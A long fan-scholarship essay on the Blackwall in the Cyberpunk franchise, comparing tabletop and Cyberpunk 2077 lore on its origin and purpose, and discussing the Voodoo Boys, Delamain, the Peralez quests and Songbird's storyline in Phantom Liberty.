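The *Cyberpunk RED* rulebook describes the project in 2045, when it is still under way. Magnificent Curtis still leads NetWatch, and he and his team have recently written software that can deal with the Black ICE and the R.A.B.I.D.S. Alt Cunningham helped them, as did a group of Transcendental Sentience AIs, the minds that emerged from whole regions of the Net. NetWatch, these AIs and the "ghosts", the people whom Soulkiller turned into data, are also secretly working together to bring the Net under control. This project appears in no official document and is known only by its name, the Black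 Wall. The rulebook doesn't explain what the project will produce or whether the new software is part of it.

Two of the short background articles in the *Cyberpunk 2077* database cover the wall. *最后防线* ("The Last Line of Defence"), a Chinese fan guide, reproduces the entry on the Blackwall itself. According to the entry, attempts to rebuild the Net after Bartmoss's attack had failed, and wild AIs were threatening corporations, usually the ones that had created them. NetWatch decided to cut its losses and sent dozens of its best netrunners to build the barrier. The entry doesn't mention any help from AIs.

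The other entry, Cyberpunk Wiki's page on artificial intelligence, also credits NetWatch's netrunners with the design, but describes the wall as "a powerful artificial intelligence with only one job". A fan-written article on the Blackwall, which the Chinese guide quotes in English, calls the wall an AI masquerading as ICE and attributes this to unnamed "various sources".

| Text | Who built the wall | What the wall is |
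|---|---|---|
| *Cyberpunk RED* rulebook | NetWatch, Transcendental Sentience AIs and ghosts | A secret project to control the Net |
| "Blackwall" entry in *Cyberpunk 2077* | Dozens of NetWatch's best netrunners | A barrier against rogue AIs |
| "Artificial Intelligence" entry in *Cyberpunk 2077* | NetWatch's netrunners | A powerful AI |
| Fan article quoted in *最后防线* | NetWatch, with help from AIs and ghosts | An AI disguised as ICE |

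The two games' accounts of who built the Blackwall can both be true. If NetWatch kept the AIs' part out of every official record, an article written thirty years later might well credit only its netrunners. The secret seems to have leaked anyway. Cyberpunk Wiki reports persistent rumours in 2077 that AIs helped to build the wall, and TheGamer mentions a belief that NetWatch succeeded only because the AIs let it, though if the rulebook is right, some of them did much more than let it happen.

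The AIs had reasons to help. *賽博朋克網警* ("Cyberpunk's Net Police"), another Chinese guide that quotes fan-written English text, describes NetWatch's partners as AIs that had survived the R.A.B.I.D.S. They and NetWatch therefore had a common enemy. Most of the ghosts wanted people to leave them alone, so a barrier that kept netrunners out of the Old Net would also suit them. According to Pondsmith and colleagues, NetWatch and the corporations fear the Transcendental Sentience AIs more than any other kind, because they are extremely powerful and nobody knows what they want.

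The two games are harder to reconcile on the project's purpose. In *RED*, NetWatch wants a deal that would let it reopen the Old Net in a form both sides could accept. In *Cyberpunk 2077*, it has given up the Old Net. Perhaps the talks failed and NetWatch built the wall as a fallback, as the database entry suggests. Or the wall may be the deal itself, with people keeping one part of the Net and the AIs keeping the other. That would explain why AIs helped build it, but neither the rulebook nor the database confirms it.

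The date is uncertain too. According to the fan article in *最后防线*, NetWatch started work on the wall in 2044. The rulebook has no separate timeline entry for that year, and its chapter on NetWatch describes the collaboration only as recent. Cyberpunk Wiki's much longer timeline doesn't mention the Blackwall under 2044 either. At best, 2044 is when the project began. The wall probably went up later, since NetWatch and its partners are still working on it in 2045.

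### What the developers have said

At the E3 trade fair in 2019, CD Projekt Red quest director Mateusz Tomaszkiewicz called the closed-off part of cyberspace a "dark place with many artifacts and secrets" that only the most experienced netrunners enter. Wallace reported this in July 2020 and wrote that the crisis had forced corporations to cut the public off from cyberspace. Wallace also wrote that NetWatch provides security for corporations, hopes to prevent "A.I. anarchy" and doesn't want history to repeat itself.

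Tomaszkiewicz gave TheGamer a fuller explanation. Nobody could shut down the old network, so the plan was to contain it behind the Blackwall and give people a new one that would be safe, though slower and smaller. In the tabletop history, people already had the CitiNets as an alternative. Tomaszkiewicz doesn't say in the interview whether the wall is an AI or whether AIs helped to build it.

In July 2020, lead quest designer Paweł Sasko told Wallace that players would learn more about how the Blackwall was made and how it works by going into cyberspace. The finished game still leaves it debatable whether the Blackwall is an AI, since only one of the game's two database entries on it describes it as one.

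Geek Native's *Cyberpunk RED expands with official Night City 2045 guide and digital tools* reported the 2026 digital release of a newer tabletop book about this period, R. Talsorian Games' *Night City 2045*, with printed copies due to ship from 24 June. According to the publisher's description, its 312 pages cover the city's history, laws, transport and utilities, along with 24 districts, 44 gangs and 23 security providers. The description doesn't mention the Blackwall, and a guide to a single city at a time when the project was still secret would be an odd place to rewrite the wall's history.

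### What it separates and how

The Blackwall doesn't follow the boundaries of the old computer systems. According to the fan article in *最后防线*, it often cuts one in half, which has led to stories of haunted data. The article gives no example, but a company's archive might lie partly in the usable Net and partly in the Old Net. An employee who opened a file on the usable side could then find that something had changed it, even though nobody there could have.

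The CitiNets of *RED* rely on isolation instead, since an AI can't reach a network it has no physical connection to. But by 2077 people are using a wide network again, and parts of it adjoin the Old Net, so the Blackwall has to work inside systems that are still running.

The same article describes the Blackwall's job as keeping out any rogue AIs that it can identify. This wording implies that some data does get across from the Old Net and that the wall has to pick out the AIs, since it would not need to identify them if it blocked everything. Neither database entry explains how it identifies them.

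This would be difficult, because AIs in the tabletop books are good at hiding. An AI that faces destruction sends out a "spore", a compressed copy of itself that has no mind until it unpacks. A guard that looked for signs of a mind might let a spore through.

The Blackwall couldn't treat every AI as an enemy either. Cyberpunk Wiki lists several that live openly among people in 2077. The Soviet Union has Geroi, built to solve the country's most urgent problems, and a corporate AI called Virginia Granchester writes admired novels. Another AI took over a Night City taxi company and made it more profitable than ever. An AI's code may not show whether anyone controls it. The wall could instead filter programs by origin, which would be simple but would fail against a program that could hide where it came from.

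According to Cyberpunk Wiki, the wall also partitions the Net with Black ICE, which makes it dangerous to people too. TheGamer describes it as designed to keep the people of Night City in as much as to keep the AIs out, and Tomaszkiewicz compared approaching it to suicide. To a netrunner who reached it, the wall would look like an unusually strong version of a familiar defence.

Nobody explains why an AI would need to pass for ICE. NetWatch may have wanted to hide the AI from the public, who had good reason to distrust AIs after the war. NetWatch may also have wanted to hide it from the rogue AIs, which would try to break ordinary ICE but might try to bargain with a wall they recognised as another mind.

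### Why the guard could go rogue

AIs in *RED* go rogue when they no longer want to work for people. The Blackwall works for people, so if it is a true AI with desires of its own, it could also go rogue.

The Blackwall's work may also change it. According to Cyberpunk Wiki, the AIs on the far side constantly test it for weaknesses, so it faces something like a permanent version of the war that first made AIs deadly. NetWatch can't protect it by moving it away from those AIs, because its purpose is to hold them back.

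To do its job well, the Blackwall may have to be quite similar to the AIs it is meant to stop. The database entry calls it powerful, and a very simple mind would probably struggle to recognise a clever one in disguise. The entry's phrase "one job" might still be a reason for optimism, because it recalls the dedicated heuristic controller, the simplest kind of AI in the tabletop books, which might never think of leaving.

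The wall could also have become an AI by accident, as some complex programs do in the rulebook. A barrier spread across much of the world's network would be a good candidate. An accidental origin would explain why some accounts call the wall a firewall and others an AI. But it doesn't fit the database entry on artificial intelligence, in which NetWatch's netrunners design an AI from the start.

The fan article in *最后防线* calls the wall a "band-aid solution" because it could go rogue, and says the Voodoo Boys, a gang of netrunners, think this is bound to happen. TV Tropes, a fan-edited site about storytelling, also reports that NetWatch regards the wall as a stopgap, but says the wall is at least trying to do its job. None of this is evidence that the wall has turned on anyone. If it did, NetWatch would be in serious trouble, because the wall could let through everything behind it.

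### What it cost

The Blackwall's first victims were the netrunners trapped behind it. According to the database entry in *最后防线*, it appeared without warning and left everyone in the Old Net with no safe way to disconnect. They couldn't survive in cyberspace indefinitely, because a netrunner's body stays in the physical world and still needs food and water.

The entry presents this as a double success for NetWatch, which had dealt with the AIs and got rid of some troublesome hackers. It gives no death toll and doesn't quite accuse NetWatch of planning the deaths. NetWatch may have had an excuse, since a public warning might also have reached the rogue AIs and given them time to cross. But if the rulebook is right that AIs helped build the wall, NetWatch had already shared the secret with some of the Old Net's inhabitants. It also knew that people went there, because its agents had spent years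 pulling them out.

The second drawback in the entry is that people gave up the major technological advances self-aware AI had brought when they put up the wall. This is probably an exaggeration, because Geroi and the others show that AI was back in daily life by 2077. The loss was therefore either temporary or limited to whatever remained in the Old Net.

The wall wasn't the only cause, either, because restrictions on AI already existed. Pondsmith and colleagues describe a 2041 case involving Rocklin Augmentics, a maker of artificial limbs. A journalist published interviews with two former Rocklin designers, who claimed that managers had given them finished prototypes and told them to sign the work as their own. The designs seemed to include a way to link several people's implants, which might have broken the AI Protocols. NetWatch searched all of Rocklin's sites for illegal AI experiments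 and monitored its data traffic. By 2045, NetWatch had brought no charges, and one of the designers had disappeared.

The Blackwall also made permanent the loss of the knowledge people had left in the Old Net in 2023. Before the wall, the Old Net was dangerous, but someone could still hope to recover that knowledge. The fan article in *最后防线* describes the loss as a sacrifice of valuable resources and knowledge for the safety of the Net.

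According to the database entry, NetWatch made up for the lost technology by creating new tools that gave it more access to the Net than it had ever had. No one else gained this access, though everyone had lost the technology. The Rocklin case shows that NetWatch could already monitor a large company before the wall existed, and the new tools extended that ability. Governments and large corporations had long paid for most of its work, so they were also the most likely to benefit.

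### How strong it is

The public in 2077 has heard for years that the Blackwall is humanity's last line of defence. The database entry in *最后防线* attributes this to corporate propaganda, which presents NetWatch's agents as the people's defenders. It also mentions mysterious attacks in cyberspace that the agents failed to cover up in time, and suggests the wall may be weaker than people believe.

Bryce Mosley, one of those agents, says so himself in the quest *I Walk the Line*. He asks V how many attacks from behind the Blackwall NetWatch neutralised in the past year. When V doesn't know, Mosley replies that nobody in Night City outside NetWatch does, and that nobody wants to. In the dialogue as TV Tropes records it, he says the Blackwall is more like "a torn-open trash bag taped over a busted window" than the great border wall people imagine will protect humanity for good.

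Mosley has a good reason to exaggerate the danger, because NetWatch is in conflict with the Voodoo Boys, who want to reach the AIs beyond the wall. But he is also admitting that his own agency's most famous achievement barely works, and the database entry, which is hostile to NetWatch, also doubts the wall's strength. He never says how many attacks there are, so V can't tell whether NetWatch deals with a handful a year or thousands.

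It is also unclear whether the attacks he means got through the wall or only reached it. Either way, NetWatch has to keep working to hold the AIs back, although people imagine the wall as a one-time solution. The secrecy also makes NetWatch's extra powers hard to challenge, because NetWatch justifies them by the threat from the Old Net and is the only organisation that knows how big that threat is.

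## Who opens the Blackwall, and what already gets through

Mosley's worst fear is that the Voodoo Boys will breach the Blackwall. They are a gang of netrunners in Pacifica, a half-built resort district of Night City, and they expect the wall to fall whatever NetWatch does. When it falls, they want the AIs behind it to think well of them. Other people in *Cyberpunk 2077* reach across the wall too, but the game follows the Voodoo Boys' attempt most closely.

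### The Voodoo Boys and their reasons

In the game's history, climate change destroys Haiti in 2062, and many refugees come to Night City to build Pacifica's hotels. When the investors later abandon the project, the workers stay on in the unfinished buildings, and a group of netrunners becomes the community's protector. Locals named the group the Voodoo Boys after an unrelated gang of the 2020s, according to J Gray of R. Talsorian Games, whom Cyberpunk Wiki quotes. The members don't use that name for themselves.

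Brigitte leads the Voodoo Boys, and Placide is her second-in-command. They earn money by stealing corporate data and hiring themselves out as netrunners, but their real interest is the Old Net. Tomaszkiewicz told TheGamer that it holds a lot of data, old programs and AIs that NetWatch can't control. According to the article, the gang hopes to enlist these AIs to help humanity progress. The fan article in *最后防线* gives a more selfish motive, saying the gang will do anything to remove the wall so that the AIs owe them something when they return.

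Approaching the AIs early makes some sense if the wall is doomed, but removing the wall would bring on the event the gang is preparing for. The plan also assumes that AIs return favours, but some in the tabletop books may not even know that people exist. Wilky LaGuerre, known as Slider, was one of the gang's netrunners. He thought piercing the wall was far too dangerous, and he broke with Brigitte and moved to Dogtown with his followers.

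### V between the gang and NetWatch

The Voodoo Boys were involved in V's troubles from the start. They wanted the Relic because it holds Johnny Silverhand's engram. Brigitte hopes to use data from the engram to contact Alt Cunningham, according to SegmentNext's *Cyberpunk 2077 Transmission Quest Walkthrough*. So the gang hired Evelyn Parker to get close to Yorinobu Arasaka, who had the Relic. Parker decided to steal it for herself and brought in V to do the job. The Voodoo Boys later attacked Parker through her implants while she was with a client, and damaged her brain.

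When V comes looking for the Voodoo Boys in the quest *I Walk the Line*, Placide first demands that V enter an abandoned mall and deal with a NetWatch agent who is working against the gang. According to Dot Esports, the agent, Mosley, tells V that the Voodoo Boys regard V as a "ranyon", a disposable agent who will die along with the target. He offers V a deal, and the player must choose whether to accept it.

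Mosley is telling the truth about Placide. If V refuses the deal, knocks Mosley out and plugs into him, Placide sets off a virus he had hidden in V. The virus kills Mosley and every other NetWatch agent on his local network. Destructoid notes that V survives only because of the Relic.

V is hardly better off trusting NetWatch. Mosley removes Placide's malware but installs his own, which V unknowingly carries back to the gang.

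Brigitte goes ahead either way. In the next quest, *Transmission*, she takes V to a chapel in Pacifica where the gang keeps its equipment. V lies in a cold bath and enters the gang's data fortress, Rezo Agwe, which shares its name with the spirit of the sea in Haitian Vodou. After reliving one of Johnny's memories, V passes through the Blackwall to talk to Alt.

If V made the deal, NetWatch uses its malware to interfere with the conversation, and Alt reacts by killing Brigitte and the netrunners with her. V wakes among the bodies and has to fight or sneak past Placide and the rest of the gang. If V refused the deal, nobody attacks. Brigitte admits that the Voodoo Boys were using V all along, and Gamer Guides confirms that V can walk out. Cyberpunk Wiki reports that these Voodoo Boys later go beyond the wall with Alt's help and disappear from public view.

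The deaths in the chapel are the base game's clearest case of something beyond the Blackwall killing people on the human side. Alt doesn't have to break through the wall because Brigitte has already opened a connection, which the agency that guards the wall then uses for its own attack. The damage results from an ordinary gang war between two sides that both wanted access.

V's return also contradicts Tomaszkiewicz's statement to TheGamer that no netrunner who tried to breach the wall had ever come back, though he may have been describing what people in the city believe. V is unusual in any case, since the Relic has already saved V from one lethal virus.

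### Gods in the network

The Voodoo Boys have their own version of Haitian religion. According to background material on Cyberpunk Wiki, they have replaced heaven and the supernatural with all-knowing AIs and the promise of eternal life in the Net, and their Vodou priests are elite netrunners.

Moyzhes and Sebag read the Voodoo Boys as a homage to the loa of Gibson's novels, noting that the gang recites sermons while entering the Net and works out of church basements and abandoned transit tunnels. In their view, the game pushes religion to the edge of society, where immigrants, convicts and monks practise it, but often makes these believers better guides to its world than the secular majority. The Voodoo Boys partly fit this view. Most people in Night City trust the wall, while the gang knows that it is weak and that there are minds behind it, although this knowledge doesn't protect Brigitte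 from Alt.

*I have seen the light*, a text on a data chip, or shard, reproduced on the Cyberpunk Wiki, shows how an outsider might interpret the Voodoo Boys' beliefs. A veteran kills someone for the gang and waits for his money. Instead, light fills his vision and "the guardian of the border between the living and the dead" appears to him. He now makes sacrifices to the loa and invites his old comrades to join him. An AI may have contacted him, but the Voodoo Boys are known for viruses that attack the nervous system, and they may have used one on him to avoid paying.

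This portrayal of Haitian religion is open to criticism. Moyzhes and Sebag cite Isiah Lavender III's complaint that cyberpunk fiction often depicts real religions in an insensitive and colonial way. They also cite John Rieder on a related colonial story about supposedly primitive people and their religions, and accept that the game contains it. These complaints are about a whole genre, and the paper's main example is a tarot quest, but they fit the Voodoo Boys well. The gang's members wear the bones and skulls of small animals as charms, distrust outsiders and betray the hero. Vodou is also a living religion, which the gang mostly applies to computers.

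Moyzhes and Sebag partly defend the game by pointing out that it also asks V, and therefore the player, to follow visions and trust intuition, so the mystical view of the world isn't confined to marginal groups. This answers the charge that only "primitive" people in Night City believe such things, but it is a weaker defence of the skulls. The gang's history is probably a better defence of how the game portrays them, because the Haitians of Pacifica have good practical reasons to distrust the corporations that hired and then abandoned them.

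### Maelstrom and Lilith

Members of Maelstrom, another Night City gang, replace as much of their bodies with machinery as they can. Some of them try to reach the Old Net through a blood sacrifice. V finds the results in *Bloody Ritual*, one of a series of jobs in which Regina Jones pays V to stop cyberpsychos, heavily augmented people who have become uncontrollably violent.

The scene takes place in an alley with a huge bloody symbol on the ground and a refrigerator full of human remains in the middle. In *How to Crack the Ritual Shard in Cyberpunk 2077*, Trock explains how the player plays through the scene. V takes an encrypted shard from a barely conscious gang member, decodes it and examines the bodies. Then the cyberpsycho, Zaria Hughes, leaps out of the refrigerator with blades extended from her arms.

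According to TV Tropes' summary of the texts found there, the gang was offering a living victim to "the abyss", which seems to mean the Old Net. A shard on Hughes implies that she wanted to bargain with the AIs and be reborn as data in return for the sacrifice. The dying man mutters the name Lilith.

Fans disagree about whether anything answered. A note in *最后防线* states as fact that Maelstrom summoned a rogue AI called Lilith, and Cyberpunk Wiki lists her among the AIs from 2077. TV Tropes suggests more cautiously that contact with the Old Net drove Hughes mad, perhaps with an AI involved. This reading fits the scene better, because V finds a name, a ritual and a violent woman with glowing red eyes, but no AI ever appears. Regina's researchers also conclude that cyberpsychosis has no single cause. They blame bad implants, drugs, trauma and the military-grade hardware that civilians now carry,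 and a Maelstrom member could easily have suffered from all of these.

An AI would also have no obvious use for a corpse in a refrigerator. A living person with computer hardware in their head might interest it more, and Maelstrom has many such people. TV Tropes mentions other allusions to Lilith in the game, so the gang may have found something real even if the ritual was useless.

Maximum Mike, a radio host in the game, encourages the wilder explanations. He wonders whether cyberpsychosis is madness leaking from behind the Blackwall, possibly because AIs are reaching through on purpose. He also knows a netrunner who has heard the wall singing in Aramaic and now believes that the Old Net is Hell. Maximum Mike also reports werewolves in Romania, and his theories aren't official just because Mike Pondsmith voices him.

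Some people use the Blackwall without any interest in what is behind it. In *Disasterpiece*, V buys an illegal braindance, a recording that lets the viewer share another person's sensations. Scavengers, criminals who kill people for their implants, made it while murdering a netrunner. According to TV Tropes, clues in the recording show that they connected him directly to the Blackwall. They did this to make a recording they could sell. If this is right, connecting someone to the Blackwall takes no great skill, though surviving the connection may.

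### Arasaka's child netrunners

The anime series *Cyberpunk: Edgerunners* (2022), which Studio Trigger made with CD Projekt Red, includes an attempt by the corporation Arasaka. It is set in Night City shortly before the game. Lucy, a netrunner in a mercenary crew, tells her boyfriend, David Martinez, that she grew up in an Arasaka facility. The company trained her and other children to dive into the Old Net and bring back data, and the dives killed some of them. The children broke out together, but only Lucy got away.

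Arasaka's motive is the simplest of any group's. The company had been hoarding uncorrupted knowledge since the DataKrash, and it sends children past the Blackwall to salvage what is on the other side. Unlike the Voodoo Boys and Maelstrom, who choose to take the risk themselves, Lucy's group had no choice. She spends the series hiding her past from Arasaka and dreaming of living on the Moon.

No rogue AI follows the children into Night City in the series. The dives still look like a serious weakness in the wall, because divers have to bring the files they salvage back across it. An AI's spore could be among those files, and a child with no way to inspect them would be an ideal carrier. The series never suggests this happened, but it shows a large corporation willing to take the risk.

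In Lucy's account, NetWatch doesn't stop the programme. It spends years hunting the Voodoo Boys but leaves Arasaka alone, though it may not have known about the programme, since Arasaka kept the children secret.

### Delamain and its runaway taxis

Delamain, an AI that took over a taxi company in Night City, had no need to cross the Blackwall. It is polite, punctual and good at its job, and it drives V and Jackie to the theft of the Relic. Cyberpunk Wiki lists it among AIs controlled by governments and corporations, although Delamain controls the company. It therefore meets the setting's definition of a rogue AI.

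Delamain's trouble starts when one of its cabs rams V's car. Delamain pays for the damage and then, in *Epistrophy*, hires V to recover seven cabs that have developed their own personalities and stopped responding to headquarters. One is thinking of driving into the water. Another, in Rancho Coronado, won't come back until V has destroyed enough plastic flamingos. The player will probably find most of this funny, but some of the cabs are afraid of going back.

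In *Don't Lose Your Mind*, the split reaches Delamain's headquarters. V gets to its core and has to decide what happens to the personalities:

- V can reset the core, which restores Delamain and destroys the others.
- V can destroy the core, which ends Delamain and frees the others to go their own way.
- If V is skilled enough at hacking, V can merge them all into a new mind. It gives up the taxi business and leaves V a car with a younger AI, Delamain Junior.

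The reset is safest for passengers, but it treats minds that can beg for their lives as a software fault. Destroying the core treats Delamain, who asked V for help, the same way. Merging them avoids picking a side, but nobody asks the cabs whether they want it, and it isn't clear how much of each mind survives.

Delamain, an AI that had run a business successfully for years, lost control of parts of itself. Nothing in the quests requires an attack from beyond the Blackwall to explain this, and the wall doesn't protect against such a failure because Delamain was already on the human side. The runaway cabs do some damage, but they aren't plotting against humanity, and V persuades several of them to return just by talking.

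### The Peralezes

The game's most disturbing story about AIs on the human side of the Blackwall follows Jefferson Peralez, a candidate for mayor, although it may not involve an AI at all. Kotaku Australia (2022) describes its two quests in detail. In *I Fought the Law*, Peralez and his wife, Elizabeth, ask V to look into the death of the previous mayor, Lucius Rhyne. V and a police detective, River Ward, discover that a booby-trapped braindance killed Rhyne and that Ward's colleague covered it up.

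A couple of days later, in *Dream On*, the Peralezes ask V for help with a break-in they can barely remember. V searches their apartment. Elizabeth misremembers the colour of the roses in her own wedding photograph, and messages on the computers show that Jefferson has memory problems too. A trail of blood leads to a hidden room, where cables run up to a dish on the roof. The dish is transmitting to a van, which V follows to a yard guarded by hired Maelstrom members. Files in the van show that someone is gradually overwriting the couple's personalities.

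Elizabeth begs V not to tell her husband, Jefferson. She says that when she suggested visiting his brother's grave, he replied that he was an only child. TV Tropes notes that the name Antonio Peralez appears in the city's columbarium, so whoever is rewriting Jefferson has probably removed a dead brother from his memory.

The culprits also know about V. On the way to meet Jefferson, V gets a threatening call from a stranger and collapses. A man with glowing blue eyes, named Mr. Blue Eyes in the game, then watches the meeting from a distance. V can't aim a gun at him, which TV Tropes takes as a sign that the caller has tampered with V's brain. It may instead be the protection that games often give to characters needed later, since Mr. Blue Eyes returns in one of the endings to hire V for a robbery on a space station.

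The game shows all of this except who is responsible. Johnny guesses that it's a rogue AI, and V half-jokingly suggests aliens. PC Gamer's *Cyberpunk 2077 sleuths are unravelling the game's biggest mystery* offers a more ordinary possibility, a group that wants to control a mayor who won't take corporate money.

The best support for Johnny's guess is a data shard from another job. It belongs to Sandra Dorsett, a netrunner at Night Corp, and describes how the company brainwashes its employees and controls them with a rogue AI. If her information is accurate, the method exists in Night City. But Night Corp would then be using the AI, whereas Johnny imagines an AI acting for itself. The link between her shard and the Peralezes also comes from players.

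*Phantom Liberty* adds a possible visual clue. TV Tropes notes that the broken red lines on V's screen during the threatening call closely resemble those around machines controlled by AIs from beyond the Blackwall. The studio may have intended the resemblance, or it may have reused an effect. Johnny recognises the equipment on the roof as an old type that Militech used, which would suggest human culprits. But PC Gamer reports Johnny's view that somebody chose old technology because modern equipment wouldn't intercept it.

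### The people with blue eyes

The Peralez story adds to an in-game urban legend that rogue AIs have taken over human bodies and secretly run politics and finance. Cyberpunk Wiki calls their supposed hosts "blue eyed people". Blue eyes are weak evidence of this, because people's eyes in Night City light up whenever they make a call or transfer money. They also glow in "dolls", people who let someone else speak through them, so Mr. Blue Eyes could be speaking for an AI or a human employer.

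Garry the Prophet, a street preacher, tells his own version, in which beings from Alpha Centauri with cold blue eyes control the politicians. He sends V to intercept a chip, and while V is away, agents in black suits take him. One of his followers says their eyes glowed blue. The decoded chip mentions Project Oracle, and the quest ends there. Garry's abduction doesn't confirm his claims about Alpha Centauri. PC Gamer suggests that he was picking up real transmissions through a faulty implant and misunderstanding them.

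Garry, Jefferson and Mr. Blue Eyes all wear the same ring, which some players take as the mark of a conspiracy. An Arasaka agent and a man at a restaurant table wear it too, so the artists may just have reused it. Other players have found that the game's files label Mr. Blue Eyes as Morgan Blackhand, the mercenary who raided Arasaka with Johnny in 2023. A leftover file name is weak evidence, since nothing in the finished game identifies him that way.

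Alt gives the rumour some support. Late in the game, she can tell V that the AIs beyond the wall badly want physical bodies, but that technology is still too crude to provide them on a large scale. That fits a handful of blue-eyed hosts better than a secret government of them.

Players probably won't find a hidden solution to *Dream On*. Patrick Mills, who wrote the quest, said he wanted V to "make a choice but not be around for the consequences", and Kotaku Australia reports that Sasko confirmed the open ending was deliberate. V still hears about some of the consequences. If V told him the truth, Jefferson calls during the credits in a panic, convinced that Elizabeth is working with his enemies and means to drug him. If V lied, Jefferson says that "they" have changed him again and that Elizabeth noticed.

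One ending of *Phantom Liberty* jumps ahead two years, and a laptop in a hospital shows what Peralez did as mayor. Gamepressure's *Phantom Liberty expanded on the most mysterious quest from Cyberpunk 2077* relays a player's comparison of the two versions. If Peralez knows that someone is rewriting him, he weakens the city police and supports NetWatch, but if he doesn't know, he expands the area where the police operate and limits NetWatch's influence. Whoever is rewriting him therefore seems to benefit from a weaker NetWatch. A rogue AI would want that, but so would any company hiding something illegal in the Net.

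## Phantom Liberty and the Blackwall as a weapon

In *Phantom Liberty*, the 2023 expansion to *Cyberpunk 2077*, the New United States of America (NUSA) wants a weapon from behind the Blackwall, where the Voodoo Boys seek allies and Arasaka seeks lost data. The NUSA, the federal state that fought a war against breakaway states in 2069 and 2070, has turned a netrunner named Song So Mi into a link to the rogue AIs there. The link is killing her, and she asks V for help.

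### Project Cynosure

According to the fan article in *最后防线*, the arms maker Militech tried to capture rogue AIs long before 2077. Its Project Cynosure was to use adaptive neural networks, which change in response to what passes through them, but the article doesn't explain how a capture would have worked. Militech abandoned the project and now wants to revive it, this time to harness the Blackwall and gain an advantage over Arasaka. The NUSA government has the same ambition but relies on skilled netrunners. Either plan could start another corporate war or a world war.

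Militech had a particular reason to want to capture AIs, because some of them may have been its own lost weapons. It was fighting Arasaka with AI-like weapons when the DataKrash struck.

### How Songbird became a weapon

Song So Mi, code-named Songbird, lived in Brooklyn before she became a spy. According to Fextralife, a game wiki, she began her secret work in her teens under Solomon Reed of the Federal Intelligence Agency (FIA). Reed had caught her hacking and threatened to hand her over to NetWatch unless she left her friends and family and joined the agency.

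The government then made Songbird do something probably worse, by NetWatch's standards, than anything Reed had caught her doing. President Rosalind Myers had surgeons implant, against Songbird's will, the hardware that connects her to the Blackwall, and ordered her to probe the wall in violation of international law.

Songbird uses the connection to talk to V while she is a prisoner, and later to kill people who are trying to stop her. The AIs corrupt more of her mind as she does so. Reed asks Slider to find her. Slider is a netrunner who left the Voodoo Boys because he thought piercing the wall was too dangerous. He makes contact, realises that her calls to V have been passing beyond the Blackwall, and dies when it overwhelms him.

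Characters and players often say that "the Blackwall" is consuming Songbird, although she blames the entities beyond it. Because the wall may itself be an AI, this loose wording can suggest that it has turned on people. But the AIs behind it could do everything attributed to the wall in her story through the opening she makes.

### Why she lies to V

Songbird first contacts V when President Myers's aircraft is about to crash in Dogtown, which the warlord Kurt Hansen controls. She promises to stop the Relic from destroying V's brain if V rescues Myers. V gets Myers to safety, but Songbird disappears, and Myers sends V to Reed, who has been a sleeper agent in Night City for seven years. They find Songbird at one of Hansen's parties. She says Hansen has a device, the Neural Matrix, that can cure both her and V.

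Songbird is lying to V about the cure, because the matrix works only once and she means to use it on herself. She also brought down President Myers's aircraft under a deal with Hansen. She then sent V to save Myers, which suggests she didn't want the president dead, or perhaps that she wanted to look innocent.

She lies because V would have little reason to raid Hansen's headquarters for a cure meant for someone else. She also has good reason not to trust the government to treat her, since it caused her illness and still needs her abilities. Johnny Silverhand's engram is overwriting V's mind much as the AIs are overwriting hers, so V can understand the lie even after suffering from it.

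### What V's choices lead to

In the quest *Firestarter*, V and Songbird are stealing the matrix when V has to choose between Songbird and Reed. V can help Songbird escape or knock her out with the Icebreaker, a program Reed gave V.

Helping Songbird leads to *The Killing Moon*, in which she tries to reach the Moon through Night City's spaceport while Myers directs an attack on it. VULKK's *The Killing Moon Walkthrough* (2023) describes a government helicopter hunting the pair and, by the time their train arrives, too many soldiers to shoot. Songbird uses the Blackwall against them, with V's help or alone, which nearly kills her. V then carries her to the train and kills the remaining soldiers with pulses from the Blackwall. On the train, Songbird confesses that the matrix can save only one of them.

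Reed is waiting at the shuttle, and V must either kill him or give Songbird up. Mr. Blue Eyes, the watcher from the Peralez story, may also have an interest in her escape. GGRecon's *Cyberpunk 2077 sequel plot teased by Phantom Liberty DLC* (2023) notes that a player with the right implants can scan him on the spaceport's observation deck.

If V uses the Icebreaker instead, Songbird realises at once what is happening and uses the Blackwall to break free. She kills many people and falls into cyberpsychosis. MaxTac, the police squad that deals with cyberpsychos, captures her. V and Reed ambush its convoy to get her back, but she drives off in the truck, crashes through the side of a building and goes down into the old Cynosure bunker.

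| V's choices | What happens to Songbird | What V gets |
|---|---|---|
| Helps her escape, then kills Reed | She leaves for the Moon | No cure |
| Helps her escape, then gives her to Reed | The NUSA takes her into custody | A cure |
| Betrays her, then kills her at her request | She dies in Cynosure | A small payment and no cure |
| Betrays her, then refuses to kill her | The NUSA takes her into custody | A cure |

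V gets the cure only by handing Songbird to the government. Chard, in *Somewhat Damaged Walkthrough and Ending Choices*, writes that the FIA can't repair the damage to her and that she will end up as the president's puppet. This is less certain in the game, because in the ending the expansion adds, set two years later, Reed has heard nothing more about her and assumes she still works for Myers.

### Inside the Cynosure bunker

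V enters the bunker in *Somewhat Damaged*, following traces that the Blackwall leaves on every machine Songbird touches. Simon Besombes, the artist who built its rooms, wanted the technology to become more advanced as the player gets closer to the source. Bare concrete gives way to metal walls, pressure chambers and servers arranged around a huge sphere.

A gate slams shut in front of V, and the Cynosure AI refuses to open it. The player can get through by disabling four terminals, or bypass them with enough technical skill. If the player disables the terminals, V crawls under the second one to disconnect it by hand, and a machine called Cerberus attacks as V comes back out.

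Unlike most enemies in *Cyberpunk 2077*, Cerberus is immune to weapons, and if it catches V, it kills them instantly. It climbs through the ceiling and searches with lasers, so V has to crouch behind crates and machinery until it leaves. V can hear it coming, and the screen glitches when it is near.

Sameteem's *How Cyberpunk 2077 Phantom Liberty became a survival horror game* describes Songbird activating a rogue AI to hunt V. She does attack V through one of the terminals. But in Chard's account, she also makes Cerberus malfunction just as it is about to impale V, and she later shouts at V to run. A simple wish for revenge explains this less well than the possibility that she has woken something she can't fully control, or that she is no longer the only mind acting through her.

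Songbird asks V to turn "it" off, meaning the core of the facility. The control computer shuts down most of the core's systems, but three don't respond, and V has to deal with them by hand:

- In the neural network room, V disconnects three cables.
- The cooling and heating controls have a fuse box on an outside walkway, which V overrides.
- In the data fortress, V overloads six servers.

The terminals for these systems are useless because the Blackwall or the AI already controls them. V succeeds by working directly on the hardware, while Cerberus keeps returning to search the rooms.

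Songbird's memories play out around V along the way. They show her deal with Hansen, an operation on her body, a meeting with Myers and her early dealings with Reed. V learns how the government treated Songbird only after agreeing to help it catch her.

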